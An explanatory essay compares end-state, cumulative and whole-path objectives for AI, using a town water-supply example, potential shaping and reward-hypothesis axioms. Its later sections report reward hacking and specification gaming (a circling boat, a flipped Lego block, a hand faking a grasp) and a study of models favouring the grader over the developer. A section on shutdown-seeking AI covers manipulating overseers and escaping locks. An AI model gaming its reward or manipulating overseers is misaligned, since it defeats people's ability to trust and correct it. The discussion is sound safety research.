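# Should an AI's objective score final outcomes or the whole path of states?

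## End states, paths and the ways to score them

An AI system that plans or learns needs an objective, a rule that ranks the courses of events the system could bring about. The rule can score only the state at the end of the task, add up scores for every moment along the way, or score the whole record, including what the system did. Designers face this choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The choice also arises in training language models, in work on preventing accidental damage, and in the theory of rational choice. Four answers have defenders: that only the final result should count, that value should add up along the way, that how the system acts matters in itself, and that the disagreement depends on what counts as a state.

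### A town's water

Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of its water supply for a year, and the AI makes one decision each quarter. A state is a description of the world, or of the part that a model covers, at one moment. Here it includes the level of the reservoir, the condition of the pipes and the residents' wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. An action is what the AI does in a quarter, such as rationing or pumping. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "ration whenever the reservoir is under half full". A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. In *Specification*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) calls a policy stationary if it depends only on the present state.

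The path, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions, written (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., s_T). The town is in state s_0 at the handover, and scoring stops at time T, called the horizon. With four quarters, T = 4.

The AI is weighing three plans. The Steady plan matches supply to rainfall. The Sacrifice plan rations water strictly for three quarters while a new reservoir fills. The Spend-down plan pumps the aquifer freely until it runs low. The table shows four numbers for the residents' wellbeing under each plan, and three ways to combine them into a single score.

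| Plan | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Last quarter | Sum | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Sacrifice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Spend-down | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 2 |

Sacrifice scores highest on the last quarter, Spend-down on the sum, and Steady on the worst quarter. The columns all use the same facts and wellbeing scale.

### Three formulas

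An end-state objective depends only on the state at the final moment:

U(s_T)

Chess is the usual example of an objective that scores only the final outcome. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The total doesn't depend on the route to the result, including how long it took. In one of the chapter's exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a robot that wanders for hours before escaping scores as well as one that walks straight out. Subtracting 1 for every step spent inside makes faster escapes score higher.

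That charge belongs to a cumulative objective, which adds up a score r for each moment:

γ r(s_1) + γ² r(s_2) + ... + γ^T r(s_T), or in short Σ γ^t r(s_t)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a score once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 all quarters weigh the same, as in the table. Over these four quarters, any γ above 0 leaves the order of the sums unchanged, because Spend-down's high scores come early. The sums leave out the starting state's score, which does not affect the ranking because all three plans share that state.

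The most general form is a history objective, which is any function of the whole path:

U(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., s_T)

An end-state objective is a special case of a sum, with every score before the last set to zero, and a sum is a special case of a function of the whole path. Designers also combine end-state and intermediate scores. *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (2017) gives a terminal reward for the patient's condition when treatment ends and an intermediate reward, which can include the cost of the treatment, after each treatment period. In optimisation research, the choice between final and cumulative reward often depends on where learning happens. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) assigns cumulative reward to problems that require learning in the field, where poor results during learning are real losses.

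The worst-quarter rule is a history objective that is not a sum. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point as the water table with three routes through a toy environment, where the rewards stay fixed but the preferred route changes with how they are combined. The paper lists practical uses for alternatives to summing, including peak performance in drug discovery, where one excellent compound is enough, and the worst outcome in self-driving. Its discounted minimum is min{r_1, γ r_2, γ² r_3, ...}. If all scores are positive, discounting has the odd effect of making a late quarter more likely to decide the ranking, because it shrinks the later scores.

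Other objectives that score the whole history require the agent to remember its past. Suppose the town tolerates one quarter a year below 5. Steady has no such quarters, Spend-down has one and Sacrifice has three. If two towns enter the last quarter with identical reservoirs, but only one has already had its bad quarter, the best action may differ between them even though their present state is the same. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state the general result that every finite trajectory can be assigned a utility, but the best decision will then generally depend on the agent's entire past unless the state description already includes the relevant memory. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues also start from preferences over whole histories, and they need an axiom beyond the standard ones for rational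 choice before a sum can represent those preferences.

A history objective can also refer to actions. A town might want its AI to tell residents the truth about water shortages, whether or not that leads to a fuller reservoir. This is a conduct preference, which concerns what the AI does or keeps true during a plan rather than what results afterwards.

Each of these formulas scores a single path, but rainfall is uncertain, so a policy can lead to many paths. The usual remedy is to take the expected score, which is the average over paths weighted by their probability. Unless the formula is a sum, scoring each path and then averaging can give a different result from averaging each quarter's wellbeing and then scoring. For example, a plan over two quarters might bring wellbeing of 2 and then 10, or 10 and then 2, with equal chances. Expected wellbeing is 6 in each quarter, so the worst expected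 quarter is 6. But the residents live through a quarter at 2 either way, so the expected worst quarter is 2. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising the peak reward made a similar swap, and so optimised a different quantity from the one intended.

### Moving the horizon

Some tasks have a natural end. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, describes a vendor of concert tickets who can add up revenue until the concert starts, because unsold tickets are worthless after that. A water supply has no natural end, so the year in the water supply example is a convention, and the ranking depends heavily on it.

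If the council reads the wellbeing index after three quarters instead of four, Spend-down leads on all counts. Its latest score is 8, against 6 for Steady and 1 for Sacrifice. Its sum is 26, against 18 and 3, and its worst quarter is also 8. The end-state objective ranks Sacrifice last after three quarters and first after four. Looking past the fourth quarter requires an assumption about later scores. If each plan stays at its fourth-quarter score (6 for Steady, 10 for Sacrifice and 2 for Spend-down), the undiscounted sums are as follows.

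| Quarters scored | Steady | Sacrifice | Spend-down | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 26 | Spend-down |
| 4 | 24 | 13 | 28 | Spend-down |
| 5 | 30 | 23 | 30 | Steady and Spend-down tie |
| 6 | 36 | 33 | 32 | Steady |
| 7 | 42 | 43 | 34 | Sacrifice |

So the sum can favour any of the three plans, depending on when scoring stops. A discount factor, γ, has a similar effect without a cut-off date. If scoring never stops, Spend-down ranks first when γ is below about 0.74, Sacrifice ranks first when it is above about 0.82, and Steady ranks first in between. The effects are similar because, as Van Roy's notes explain, a discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum when scoring stops at a random time, after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The two thresholds correspond to average horizons of roughly 3.9 and 5.6 quarters.

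Van Roy suggests the long-run average for systems that run for a very long time, such as internet switches. Over an endless future, the first three quarters don't affect this average, so the plans score 6, 10 and 2, the same as they do on the last quarter. This cumulative objective therefore ranks the plans as an end-state objective would.

A fixed horizon also changes which actions make sense near the end. Drawing the aquifer down in the first quarter lowers the score, because the town needs the water later, but doing so in the last quarter does not, because nothing afterwards is scored. Strategies for finite-horizon problems should therefore depend on the time as well as the state, as *modern adaptive control and reinforcement learning*, a University of Washington draft text, advises.

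### Training reward, learned preference and evaluation

An AI's "objective" can mean three things. The training reward is the number used to adjust the system during training. The learned preference is what the trained system tends to pursue, including in situations its training never covered. The evaluation is the test people use to judge the system. In the town, the reward might score the end state, using a wellbeing survey at the end of the year. The trained system might have come to favour a high reading on the reservoir gauge, because the gauge and the survey always rose together in training. The council might evaluate the whole path by going through twelve months of complaints.

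*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, presents small test worlds in which an agent moves around a grid and sees a reward, but the experimenters judge it by a performance function that it never observes. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes one of these worlds, where a box sits in the direct path to the goal. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it cannot get it out again. This does not change the visible reward, but it lowers the hidden performance score. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the hidden function written down, and it exists only implicitly in the behaviour the designer wants.

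Closing this gap would not guarantee good behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran language-model agents in several of the same worlds, including some where the visible reward equals the safety score. The agents averaged about 46 in one of these and about −34 in another, so something other than a faulty objective limited their scores.

The step from reward to learned preference is harder to observe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be thoughts about reward. Turner compares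 this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

Højmark and colleagues tested how far a model's behaviour follows the grader, the process that assigns the reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and the developer wanted the opposite; in the other, these preferences were swapped. The difference in how often the copies used the style measures how far the model follows the grader over the developer. This difference tended to grow across successive versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader stayed fairly flat. In the late version, even keeping a promise to a supervisor depended strongly on what the model believed the grader rewarded.

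This result weakens the expectation that trained systems will not pursue reward, at least for language models, which already have a concept of a grader. It does not fully refute Turner, whose claim concerns an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The experiment also does not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Either way, training on an end-state reward does not by itself produce a system with end-state preferences, and a proof about an ideal maximiser of a formula applies to a trained system only to the extent that training has made the system resemble that maximiser.

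### Where language models fit

In training language models, an outcome reward scores only the finished result, while a process reward scores the steps taken, either one by one or over the whole run. In one formal sense, this is the distinction between end states and paths. In Van Roy's model of a language model solving mathematics problems, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a small unit of text). The reward is zero until the language model ends its message with a verifiably correct solution.

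But the states here are strings of text. If the town's AI considers draining the reservoir in its reasoning and then rejects the idea, the town keeps its water. A process reward might still penalise that reasoning, and an outcome reward might approve the final plan before any valve has moved. The last state in Van Roy's model also contains every earlier token, so a score on the "end state" can depend on the whole written path. Text states correspond more closely to states of the world when a model acts through tools, because some steps then change a database or a pump. Even so, a result about grading reasoning steps needs further argument before it counts as evidence about an AI's conduct in the world.

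### Gaming, harm on the way, and sacrifice

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with an office robot. The robot hacks its reward if it switches off its vision so that it finds no mess, and it causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster. A model can hack its reward without being motivated by reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader.

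How easily an AI can game an objective depends on which measurements it can reach as well as on the formula. Suppose the water AI can add a false 5 to one quarter's reading. Sacrifice still wins under the end-state rule, with 15, and Spend-down still wins under the sum, with 33. But under the worst-quarter rule, which looked the most protective, the winner changes from Steady to Spend-down, because the false reading raises Spend-down's dry last quarter from 2 to 7, while Steady's worst quarter is 6. A different opportunity to cheat would give a different result.

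Objectives differ in whether they permit harm that the AI repairs before the end. In a fourth plan, the AI cuts off the supply for a quarter and then restores it, giving wellbeing of 6, 1, 6, 6. The end-state objective ranks this plan level with Steady. The sum ranks it lower, at 19 against 24, but would still favor the interruption if it gained 6 points elsewhere. A conduct preference against cutting people off could rule out the plan whatever the total.

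The remaining question is whether an objective rewards making the present worse to get a better finish. In the interrupted plan, the bad quarter brings no later benefit, while in Sacrifice, the three bad quarters make the 10 possible. An end-state objective favors Sacrifice at any horizon from the fourth quarter on because it gives the bad quarters no weight. A sum also favors Sacrifice once it covers seven quarters. Some such sacrifices are prudent, as when a town puts up with roadworks to replace its pipes, so an objective that ruled them all out would also be a poor one.

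## The case for scoring only the final result

Designers often know what success looks like without knowing how to achieve it. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can recognise checkmate but cannot tell whether giving up a knight on move twelve was wise. Randløv (1998) pointed out in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that such a person could still train a chess program by giving it no feedback during the game and a reward or penalty at the end. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess this way, from the results of games against itself.

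An AI's designer may know what result they want but not how to reach it, which is the main reason to score only the final result. Rewarding an intermediate step adds a guess about how to get there, and a capable learner may find a way to collect that reward without producing the result.

### Knowing the goal but not the route

Gerald Tesauro began training a program to play backgammon in 1991, and by 1995 it played almost as well as the experts. Randløv reports that it handled one opening position differently from them, and that a mathematical analysis found the program's strategy was better. A designer who had rewarded the opening moves that experts approved of would have trained the program not to play the better move. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a similar example from Go in *Specification gaming*. DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised human experts with its 37th move in a game against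 Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. They argue that an agent's ingenuity produces good new solutions if the objective is right and cheating if it is wrong.

Chess suits this approach because the designer can write the objective down exactly. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, notes that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win. Objectives for other tasks are harder to specify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. A better description of the finished stack would also require the red block to be right side up, with its bottom face lined up with the top of the blue block. In another case, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover the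 hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Scoring only the result therefore does not prevent reward hacking. A defender of end-state objectives can reply that the designer has to describe the finished stack under any objective, and that rewarding steps also requires a correct theory of how to stack. That reply is good when the result is easy to inspect but weaker when it can be faked, as with the hovering hand, because watching the steps might reveal what the final picture doesn't show.

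### Agents that went in circles

The best-known failures of step rewards come from reward shaping, the practice of giving extra reward for progress so that an agent learns faster. In a 1999 paper on shaping, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describe a soccer-playing agent that received a reward for touching the ball, because possession helps a team win. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could.

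In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their early experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal. Circling was also easier because a bicycle is very stable on circles of a certain size.

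OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average the agent scored 20 percent more than human players.

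In all of these cases the agent could return to a rewarded situation and collect the reward again. Giving a single reward at the finish line removes that opportunity. An agent that gets 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else gains nothing from hitting targets in a lagoon. More generally, Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that a reward signal should express the goal and leave out advice on how to reach it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quotes this passage.

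These examples do not show that rewards along the way always fail. The bicycle agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for retreating. A penalty for retreating would have changed its total reward, and Ng, Harada and Russell worked out exactly how to set one in their 1999 paper.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Their method, potential shaping, begins with a function Φ that gives every state a number, called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. For each step from a state s to the next state s', the designer adds this to the ordinary reward:

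F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over a path of T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1), and the next one, after multiplication by γ, contributes −γΦ(s_1). Those terms cancel. So does every other term except one for the last state and one for the starting state, which leaves

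γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The route has dropped out, apart from its length and its two ends.

Suppose the bicycle rides a circle of four steps through points A, B, C and D, which lie 3, 2, 1 and 2 units from the goal. The table compares a reward of +1 for each step towards the goal with potential shaping, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discount.

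| Step | Distance to goal | +1 per step closer | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 to 2 | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | 2 to 1 | +1 | +1 |
| C to D | 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 |
| D to A | 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 3 to 3 | +2 | 0 |

A designer could try to fix the simple +1 rule by adding a large prize for arriving, but unlike potential shaping, this requires calculating how large the prize must be, which depends on the discount factor γ. If the task ends on arrival, riding straight from A to the goal beats circling forever once the prize exceeds about 3.5 at γ = 0.9, or about 48.5 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, no finite prize is enough if the agent can keep riding forever.

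With discounting at γ = 0.9, potential shaping gives about +1.03 for the first lap from A, where the undiscounted sum was 0. The agent can't exploit this, because every endless path that starts at A collects the same total from shaping, −Φ(A), which is 3. The agent gets this total whether it circles forever, rides to the goal and stays there, or never leaves A. Only the ordinary reward for reaching the goal differs between these paths.

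*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the general argument. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. That leaves only −Φ(s_0), which depends on the starting state, and the policy doesn't affect where the agent starts. Adding the shaping therefore changes every policy's expected score by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best. This holds for any transition dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another.

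Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward which leaves the best policies unchanged under all possible dynamics must be potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues show that knowing some transitions are impossible, as when a wall separates two squares of a grid, usually does not give a designer more freedom. Potential shaping remains the only safe addition as long as the known facts allow that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions might lead to them. They compare potential shaping to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to climb from one point to another does not depend on the path. A designer who knows a particular task's dynamics completely has more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in each task.

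This result makes end-state objectives considerably more practical, because a designer can score only the final result and still give the agent feedback at every step. If the designer uses any end-state objective U as the potential, without discounting, the step rewards add up to U(s_T) − U(s_0). This is the final score minus a constant, so the total depends only on where the agent finishes.

In tasks that end after a finite time, potential shaping can change which plan ranks highest, because the term for the last state does not disappear. Suppose the town in the water example cares only about the residents' wellbeing in the last quarter. To help the AI learn, the designers add undiscounted potential shaping with the reservoir level as the potential, starting from a level of 5. One plan ends with wellbeing of 6 and a reservoir at 3, and another ends with wellbeing of 5 and a reservoir at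 8. The first plan should rank higher. With the shaping, it scores 6 + 3 − 5 = 4 and the second scores 5 + 8 − 5 = 8, so the second plan wrongly ranks higher.

Setting the potential of every final state to 0 fixes this. The scores are then 6 − 5 = 1 and 5 − 5 = 0, which restores the original order. The town may well care about the leftover water, but then the objective itself should include the reservoir. Without discounting, any number works as long as it is the same for every final state. If γ is below 1 and the task can end at different times, the number has to be 0, because γ^T times any other number would depend on when the agent stopped.

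Jenner and colleagues avoid the problem by treating an ended task as a state that leads back to itself forever. At γ = 0.9, an agent that finishes in a state with a potential of 8 then receives −0.8 at every later step, and the discounted total of these penalties exactly cancels the leftover term. Software that stops the episode never applies them. With a fixed time limit, the potential has to depend on the time as well as the state, because the same reservoir level needs its usual potential in the middle of the year and a potential of 0 at the end. Jenner and colleagues also derive this extension.

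### When a means becomes an end

Many systems learn a reward from people's choices instead of having designers write it by hand, and people choose with the future in mind. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* gives the example of a robot in a grid that has to reach a treasure in the top right corner. A person watches two short clips, neither of which reaches the treasure, and picks the better one. The standard learning method assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip, so it predicts no preference between these two. But people tend to pick the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure. To fit this choice, the method assigns reward to squares near the treasure, which have no worth in themselves.

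Marklund and colleagues study what follows from this mistake. They distinguish terminal goals, which people value for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people value as means. Their example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state, and a large number M in the terminal state. At each step, the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε. A move from the instrumental state leads straight to the terminal state, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The objective is the average reward per step over unlimited time.

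Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state, then starts again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in the extended version that its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is about 9.8 here.

Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it is M/20, or 50, instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, an agent that stays in the instrumental state collects 50 at every step, while an agent that keeps moving averages only about 10.3 because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. An agent maximising the faulty reward therefore stays, and its average true reward is −1, the worst possible in this world. The terminal state still has the highest reward, 1,000, but the agent doesn't go there because that would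 mean another long wait.

The general result concerns a faulty reward that blends the true reward r with the value V* of each state, which measures how much future reward the best policy can expect from there, relative to its long-run average. Up to a change of scale and a constant, the faulty reward equals

(1 − β) r + β V*

where β, the degree of conflation, lies above 0 and at most at 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the policy that maximises the faulty reward gets −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 1.1 percent is already sufficient. They also prove that the standard learning method can produce complete conflation. If people compare pairs of single steps with the future in mind, and the method has unlimited data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips it is a mixture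 of reward and value, and the severe failure still occurs.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the example that make a slight conflation so harmful. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, other states offer good prospects but have a reward well below average themselves, and the agent can occupy them as often as it likes. The proof covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work and concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

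Some evidence of the pattern outside this example comes from a video game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, whereas the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned to value the short abstentions might keep producing them and never cure the patient, because a cured patient needs no therapist and so provides no more reward. The provider could correct that behaviour, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step.

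Potential shaping avoids this failure because it rewards a change in prospects, whereas the faulty reward was for having good prospects. With V* as the potential in the three-state example, and no discounting, the shaping reward is about +979 for entering the instrumental state, 0 for staying there, about +11 for going on to the terminal state, and −990 for returning to the start. These rewards add up to 0 over a full cycle, and an agent that stays gets only the true reward of −1 each step. But the guarantee depends on getting the changes right. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on a closely related reward, the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best available one. It preserves the best policies when it is exact, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of finite tasks.

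The theorem only partly supports end-state objectives. The true reward in the example is a long-run average over every visit to the terminal state, so Marklund and colleagues defend a cumulative objective that counts only ends. Someone who thinks wellbeing in each quarter is an end in itself can accept everything in the paper. The result counts against rewarding states that are only means to an end, and it supports scoring only the last state when no earlier state is valuable in itself.

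### An AI whose only goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making AI safer by giving it a single final goal of being shut down. They would place the AI in an environment where it cannot easily achieve this goal, so that it does the tasks people want as a means to being shut down. For example, designers could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and give the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learned to break the lock without permission, it would use this ability to shut itself down.

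Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages in giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, since a designer could define it as computing usage below a certain threshold. The designer could also train the AI to pursue this goal by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. Finally, the goal works as a tripwire, because an AI that becomes able to escape control switches itself off, and its developers learn that their controls have failed.

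The remaining advantage concerns instrumental incentives, which are reasons to seek something only because it helps to achieve something else. Consider an AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making them, it still thinks there is a small chance that it miscounted, so it has a reason to make more, check again and acquire resources for further checks. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to shut down cannot entrench itself after it succeeds, and while it is still thinking, it can be certain that it has not yet shut down. It might still take precautions beforehand, in case a failed attempt led people to block further attempts. Goldstein and Robinson answer that trying to disempower people first would be riskier for the AI than making a reasonable attempt at shutdown.

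Nate Soares and colleagues raised the main objection in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, which means accepting correction. An AI with the goal of being shut down has a reason to manipulate people into doing it. It could become dangerous by behaving so alarmingly that they press the shutdown button, or it could persuade them to press it all the time and so be useless. Soares and colleagues preferred an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

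Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers can adjust the environment until manipulation serves the AI's goal less well than doing the work. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers could respond with a slow shutdown, cutting its computing power to just above zero so that it can neither manipulate anyone nor speed up the shutdown. An AI that foresaw this would do better to draw the animals. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest testing a development process on shutdown-seeking AIs before using it to build AIs with other goals, though the deployed systems would then lack the tripwire.

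This reply has some force, because a failed attempt often ends with the AI switched off. But it relies on the environment for nearly all the safety. The objective doesn't penalize frightening or deceiving people on the way to shutdown, just as a pure end-state objective doesn't penalize damage that an agent repairs before the finish. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that training might produce a slightly different goal. The AI might come to care about pressing the button and disconnect the button from the power, or it might try to be shut down as many times as possible. An AI that saw all its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy the world to eliminate every copy. Their examples of capabilities to guard against include hacking and internet access, which current AI systems already have, so a tripwire today would have to protect something harder to reach.

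Marklund and colleagues add that rewarding an AI for each step towards being shut down gives it a reason to keep taking such steps and never finish. It would then stay switched on to keep collecting the rewards.

### Learning from a reward that rarely comes

The most common practical complaint about end-state objectives is that agents learn slowly from them. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If a task takes 20 steps with four possible actions at each, and only one sequence succeeds, a random attempt has about one chance in 1.1 trillion. Until the agent succeeds once, every attempt gets the same score, so it has nothing to learn from. A penalty for failing also doesn't show which action was the mistake. Randløv gives the example of a bicycle agent that falls over after turning the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again.

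Learning this way can take many attempts. Randløv's agent that learned only to balance, with a penalty for each fall as its sole feedback, fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 simulated seconds. In the first 151 attempts of one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. Tesauro's backgammon program needed more than a million games, more than a person could play in a lifetime. That was acceptable because the program could easily play against itself. A robot that breaks when it falls, or an AI that manages a real town's water for a year at a time, gets far fewer attempts.

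Potential shaping is one reply, since it gives frequent feedback without changing which policies are best. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential shaping leads to the same updates throughout learning as leaving the reward alone and starting those estimates at values given by the potential. For a broad class of methods for choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of which states are promising, which experience can correct.

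The reply is weaker than the theorem may suggest. The theorem guarantees that the best policies stay the best, but an agent that stops learning early may have found none of them, and a misleading potential can delay it further. Designing a useful potential also requires some idea of which states lead to success, which the chess novice lacked. The novice can still guess, because a bad potential lengthens training but leaves the objective intact, whereas a badly guessed ordinary step reward can send the agent in circles permanently. Better algorithms have also reduced the need for guesses. About twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm's experiments, researchers used newer methods to train a single agent to steer a simulated bicycle to its target without any shaping.

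## The case for adding up value along the path

The wellbeing of a town's residents in March is as much an end in itself as their wellbeing in December, and a cumulative objective counts both. The examples of the circling bicycle and the climber stuck on a ladder don't count against rewarding states like these, which matter in themselves.

Residents live through every quarter of the year, but an objective that scores only the last one does not penalize nine months of thirst if the reservoir is full by New Year's Eve. Its score also depends heavily on the date. Reading the index one quarter later lowered Spend-down's end-state score from 8 to 2, but raised its sum only from 26 to 28. The sum's ranking still depends on the horizon, but one more quarter can change the gap between two plans by at most 10 points, which matters less as the record grows longer.

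An undiscounted sum also subtracts the same amount for a dry quarter whenever it happens. A later repair doesn't cancel that loss, though enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it.

Adding up value along the path also has a practical advantage, because the discounted total from any state equals the reward for the next step plus γ times the total from the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on it. An agent that knows the value of each state can choose well from the present state alone. *Dynamic programming*, the family of methods that solves long problems one step at a time, depends on the same property.

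### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

On one reading, the hypothesis is trivially true. To make an agent follow a certain rule, the designer can give a reward of +1 for each action the rule prescribes and −1 for any other. But a designer who can do this already knows the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. The interesting version of the hypothesis is therefore that a reward can capture a whole ranking of policies.

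Bowling and colleagues worked out which rankings qualify. They begin with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. Four conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
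- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value reproduces the ranking. This already gives a sum in a weak sense, because the designer can set the reward for each step to the resulting change in u, and the changes telescope as they do in potential shaping. But each reward then depends on the entire past. The hypothesis becomes substantial only if the reward depends on the latest experience alone, which makes it a Markov reward.

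### What the fifth axiom rules out

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a single step, such as a quarter of rationing. Write t·A for rationing followed by A. With no discounting, the axiom requires indifference between these two lotteries:

½(t·A) + ½B and ½(t·B) + ½A

Both lotteries give an even chance of rationing and an even chance of each future, and they differ only in which future the rationing delays. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them, even if A is a decade of plenty and B a decade of drought. The agent therefore can't count a quarter of rationing as less bad because plenty follows it, or as worse because drought does. With discounting, the two weights become 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). Putting the same step before two futures can then only multiply the difference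 in value between them by γ.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ give

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and every history h that follows it. The discount can vary from step to step between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 throughout gives a plain total, a fixed value below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a value of 0 cuts off everything later, as at the end of a game.

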